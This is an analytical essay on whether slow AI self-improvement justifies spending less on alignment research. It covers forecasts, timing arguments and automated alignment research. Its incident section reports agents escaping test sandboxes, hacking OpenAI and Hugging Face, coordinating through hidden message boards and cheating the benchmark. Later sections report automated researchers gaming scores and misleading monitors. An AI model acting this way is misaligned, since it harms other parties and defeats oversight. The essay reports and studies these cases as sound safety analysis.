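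An acceleration might also reach some abilities long before others. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to come first in work that a computer can check, such as mathematics, programming and making algorithms faster. Economic statistics would then be a poor warning, because AI research could speed up a great deal before most businesses noticed a difference.

Revenue from more capable models also pays for more chips, which are used to build better models. This loop can speed up progress even if AI contributes nothing to research, and Anthropic's rapid revenue growth suggests that the loop is already under way.

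### Forecasts, and how plausible "slow" is

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help will exist by the end of 2028. In *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, 2026), he argues that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a person a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, and that current models can already do these tasks. He also cites Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks it isn't unreasonable to expect that by the end of 2026 AI will manage tasks that take a person about 100 hours.

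OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. This is a target, not a forecast, though by its own measurements the company met its previous target.

These predictions are about what AI will be able to do, not how fast it will progress. A system that can build its successor might still barely accelerate progress if it needs too much computing power or if improvements are too hard to find. METR asked about speed directly in a pilot study published in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%.

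Self-improvement counts as slow here if AI never makes effective compute grow more than three times as fast as it does now before the end of 2029. The predictions of METR's forecasters imply a roughly 80–92% chance of slow self-improvement by this definition.

Clark's forecast leads to a lower figure. Davidson and Houlden, whose simulation the previous section described, give about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. Multiplying this by Clark's 60% gives a 36% chance of fast self-improvement and a 64% chance of slow self-improvement. This calculation is crude because it assumes that a company would use such a system at once and at full scale, and it ignores the possibility that the pace of progress triples before AI can do all the research.

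A probability of about 65–85% for slow self-improvement seems reasonable. METR's forecasters made their estimates before Claude led a quarter of Anthropic's research, which is a reason to go below their range. But nobody has yet measured even a lasting doubling in the pace of research, agents still do badly at choosing what to work on, and the need to run experiments may limit how much agents speed up research. Even at 85%, the chance of fast self-improvement would be about one in seven.

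AI could progress very rapidly even if self-improvement is slow in this sense. If Epoch's index keeps rising by 14 points a year, the best models at the end of 2029 will score about 45 points higher than the best models of September 2026. That is nearly three times the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code.

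## Whether slow self-improvement would justify spending less

If AI improves itself slowly, people will have longer to learn from each generation of systems before the next arrives. A funder might conclude that most alignment research can wait. Misaligned behaviour should appear first in systems too weak to do lasting damage, developers will have to fix it to keep their customers, and researchers who start later will know what kind of system they have to align. Waiting works only if people notice the early failures and act on them, and if enough time remains for the research those failures turn out to require.

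### When work on a distant danger is worth most

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), argues that the value of work can depend enormously on when people do it. His reason for delay, which he calls nearsightedness, is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or how best to tackle it. Someone who spends ten years working to make self-improving AI safe may later learn that another risk was larger, that regulation was the better approach, or that AI companies would have done the same work anyway.

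Other kinds of work are more useful the earlier they happen. A movement heading in the wrong direction benefits most from changing course early, and training helps people for the rest of their careers. Ord thinks one extra hour spent recruiting people could eventually produce a hundred hours of work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so if a theory needs six steps of two years each, hiring more people won't finish it in less than 12 years. Ord is least sure about this last reason for starting early, because the business examples he knows of involve a couple of years at most.

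He concludes that people should first set a direction and build skills, money and influence, leaving most research on specific risks until later. Such research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. He makes an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or attracts other researchers to it.

When Ord wrote this, the experts in one survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, then 26 years away. AI researchers now give a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The definitions differ, but the forecast date is only two years later than it was 12 years ago, so much of the period in which Ord recommended waiting is over.

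### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson's *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017) makes a stronger case for delay by comparing AI systems to organisations. Firms and governments are far more powerful than any individual, yet they mostly stay under control because law, competition, social norms and politics punish the ones that do harm. The people who run an organisation also have good reason to keep control of it, so outsiders needn't study its inner workings. Hanson expects the same to be true of AI, except in the case of "foom", the sudden leap that Yudkowsky expected a single project to make, because nobody else could then keep the system in check.

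In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson added that money saved now can buy more later, and that useful safety work usually starts from a concrete design. He compared early safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to create a field to study nuclear war. At the time, he thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

His argument depends on how "lumpy" progress is. Suppose people expect such AI in 200 years on average. If it could arrive all at once in any year, the chance that it arrives next year is about 0.5%, and somebody should prepare now. If it has to arrive through thousands of small improvements, that chance is close to zero, and people will have warning before it arrives.

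By Hanson's own standards, the time for waiting is mostly over, because companies now sell agents and publish accounts of how they fail, which gives researchers concrete designs to study. His argument still counts against research on systems unlike any that exist. The comparison with organisations is also weaker for extinction, because punishment gives owners a reason to avoid harm only if somebody is left to impose it, and no company could compensate the victims.

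*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to a later version of his argument, calls very rapid self-improvement "a huge crux". A funder who accepts the previous section's estimate of a 65–85% chance of slow self-improvement would still expect a 15–35% chance that waiting fails.

### One unit of research now or in five years

Suppose a funder can pay for one unit of research now, or invest the money and pay for research in five years. At a real return of 5% a year, the money will then buy 1.28 units. Research done at that point is fully relevant to the systems of the time. Research done now is only partly relevant, but the relevant part gains value each year as other researchers build on it. If the relevant share is w and later work adds a fraction g each year, a unit of research now is worth

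w · (1 + g)⁵

in five years' time. The funder should wait if this is less than 1.28.

Waiting may also turn out to be too late, if dangerous systems arrive within the five years. In that case, assume that the delayed research is worth nothing and the early research is worth w, because nobody had time to build on it. The table uses made-up values for three kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Still relevant (w) | Gain per year (g) | Value of a unit now | Pay now if the chance of being too late exceeds |
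|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a fault in one current model | 10% | 10% | 0.16 | 92% |
| Developing a training method | 40% | 15% | 0.80 | 54% |
| Building shared tests and training researchers | 80% | 20% | 1.99 | 0% |

Slow self-improvement lowers the chance of being too late, which favours waiting, but it also makes AI systems in five years more like today's, so research done now stays more relevant. If slowness raised the relevance of a training method from 40% to 70%, a unit now would be worth 1.41, and the funder should pay for it at once even if there were no chance of being too late.

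The example covers only one unit. A funder who postponed all spending would have to spend a much larger sum in a short time, in a field that had lost many of its specialists, so each unit would probably cost more than it does now.

### Why slow does not mean distant

Researchers often use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They call a takeoff slow if it is smooth, and *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that a smooth takeoff could easily come sooner than a sudden one. If early systems are useful, they attract investment and speed up research years before a sudden leap would have happened.

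Slow self-improvement would justify spending less only if AI took longer to become dangerous than alignment took to solve, and nobody knows how long either will take. Developers can have a faulty system for years without knowing how to fix it. Once somebody finds a solution, other developers have to be convinced that it works and is worth its cost. If the research took eight years and adoption another four, ten years of gradual progress would not be enough.

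Paul Christiano expects gradual change and still favours alignment research. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even that would be fast, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from 2019, he says that safety work is worthwhile because the risk is large, few people work on it, and they can make progress. None of these reasons depends on a sudden leap, although the shortage of people is a weaker reason now that funding has grown so much.

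Gradual change could leave more of the outcome to alignment research. In a sudden leap, the outcome depends on the methods the leading project has ready. If change takes years, many developers will make many decisions about how to train and supervise their systems, and better methods could improve each of them. However, those methods have to be cheap enough for nearly every developer to use, and making them cheaper also takes research. A safe method that adds 1% to the cost of training might spread by itself, while one that doubles the cost probably wouldn't.

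### Losing control gradually

Waiting for failures works only if people can notice them. Christiano has described a slow catastrophe in which AI systems get steadily better at improving whatever people can measure, such as reported crime or quarterly profit, while the things people want get worse and society becomes too dependent on the systems to change course. In his 2019 interview, Hanson says he took this as a claim that smarter agents are harder for their employers to control, and that he knows of no support for that claim in the economics literature. According to Hanson, Christiano replied that he had meant something else. Hanson added that even a good argument of this kind would show only that the consequences could be especially bad, not that people must start work far in advance.

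Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose control even if no AI system ever seized power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A government that collects most of its revenue from wages has to keep its workers reasonably healthy and educated. If AI did nearly all the work and the revenue came from data centres, the government would have less reason to care what people want. Each step towards this could be sensible for whoever took it and involve no failure, as when a company replaces its staff with cheaper AI.

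Hanson replies that every generation has slowly lost control of the world to its successors, and he isn't convinced that preventing this would be worthwhile when the successors are machines. People who want humans to keep control will disagree, and evidence about the speed of AI progress can't settle that disagreement. Voters might also stop the process before they lost their influence, which would be easier if it were slow, but they would have to recognise it in time. Aligning each system with its owner would not prevent a gradual loss of human control, so this concern is a stronger reason for research on institutions, and on what whole economies of AI systems would do, than for research on making one model follow instructions.

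### Whether failures led to correction in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environments where the company was testing their skill at cyberattacks, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left one another messages and divided up the work. Most of this work was an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198.

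OpenAI had about six weeks to prevent the intrusion. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July, the security team rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, but the people leading the response didn't know how significant the messages were. The agents had a new message board by 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

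Slower progress alone wouldn't have fixed this. OpenAI already monitored its agents' written reasoning in many other settings, but not in these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Training may also have encouraged the behaviour, because agents were sometimes rewarded for answers they got by cheating.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI is expanding the training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says this work has delayed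 its research at significant cost.

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and other states asked it to preserve documents. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. But it asked them to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore leaves out the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June, which matter most for judging whether early signs lead to correction.

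OpenAI seems to have improved its security faster than its models' behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved in September, still tended to go beyond what users had authorised.

These events give Hanson some support. Companies corrected a serious failure mostly at their own expense, and the legal system began to act. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, Shlegeris (2022) similarly expects slow progress to reveal alignment problems in weaker systems, so that industry works on them and people motivated by existential risk play a smaller part. This is a reason for outside funders to spend less on faults like these. But the correction came only after the agents had harmed another company, and investigators could reconstruct what happened because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. A more capable system that concealed its reasoning might give no such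 warning.

### Leaving the research to AI

Waiting would look more attractive if AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. The most detailed test is an August 2026 study by Anthropic, which an earlier section mentioned. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of failure to reduce, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each failure, the study worked like this:

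1. Four agents survey the published research.
2. Five others work in parallel. Each proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent uses the method to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five public tests and rejects it if its general abilities have clearly suffered. The agents share the scores and try again, for up to 48 hours.

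Each test measures what share of the gap to a perfect result the method closes, and the score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third scores 43%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 63%, so agents gain little by neglecting one test.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also helped on a test that the agents hadn't been told about, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results.

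The comparison between agents and human researchers in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* favours the agents. They tried roughly 150 methods per failure, so their best score is partly luck, while the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. A chart shows the agents scoring 85% on deception and people 20%, but the human score is an average over six researchers. According to the text, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

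Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a company would need. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 a 60-hour limit to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced these scores, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace it.

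All ten failures already had tests. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have no test to improve against when a failure is new or very rare. Some failures may also appear only after days of work, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. Alignment could then fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the study of weak supervisors from the previous section, the agents' best method produced no statistically significant improvement in Claude Sonnet 4.

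### Whether people could trust the results

Automated researchers also sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden method. This counts only the cheating detected by a monitor built on the same Claude model as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but says future models may not.

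Research can also be wrong without any attempt at sabotage. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that much alignment research has no clear standard of success and that people make systematic errors in judging it. For example, somebody has to decide whether good behaviour in a hundred tests means a new model is safe to release. If developers train agents to produce research that reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will mostly be ones the reviewers can't see. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and people can check code much more easily than a judgement about safety.

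Combining many results is also less reliable when they share assumptions. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all be wrong if it were, that chance is at least 5%. Copies of one AI system share their training and are likely to share assumptions, so thousands of additional studies by them might add very little evidence. In most sciences, later results would eventually expose the error, but with a sufficiently powerful system, people might discover it only after release.

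If self-improvement is slow because AI agents are poor at deciding what to study, they will be poor at deciding what to study in alignment too. If it is slow because experiments need scarce computing power, capable AI researchers might be available while capability still rises gradually. A funder who plans to leave alignment to automated researchers therefore needs progress to be slow for the second reason.

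### What to pay for first

Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run. In the earlier Anthropic study, an agent cost $22 an hour, including the expense of training models. At either price, a funder has little reason to hire people to improve scores on existing tests. People are more useful for building tests for failures that no existing test covers, finding out whether a good score means anything, and checking the agents' work. Anthropic expects that evaluating ideas could replace producing them as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

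Much of this work belongs in the last row of the earlier table, so slow self-improvement doesn't make it worth delaying. The same is probably true of basic research. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that if the world changes a lot before superhuman AI arrives, plans for particular institutions may be outdated by the time people need them, while more foundational work could keep its value. Repairs to one company's current models can wait, or outside funders can leave them to the company.

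A funder with $100 million to spend over ten years might have planned to spend $60 million in the first three, in case AI began to improve itself quickly. If the funder became confident that this wouldn't happen, $35 million might be enough for those years, mostly for tests, monitoring methods and training researchers. The other $25 million would be available for problems that only later systems reveal. The funder could agree in advance to spend that money sooner if AI companies reported that AI had doubled their pace of progress and the increase had lasted.
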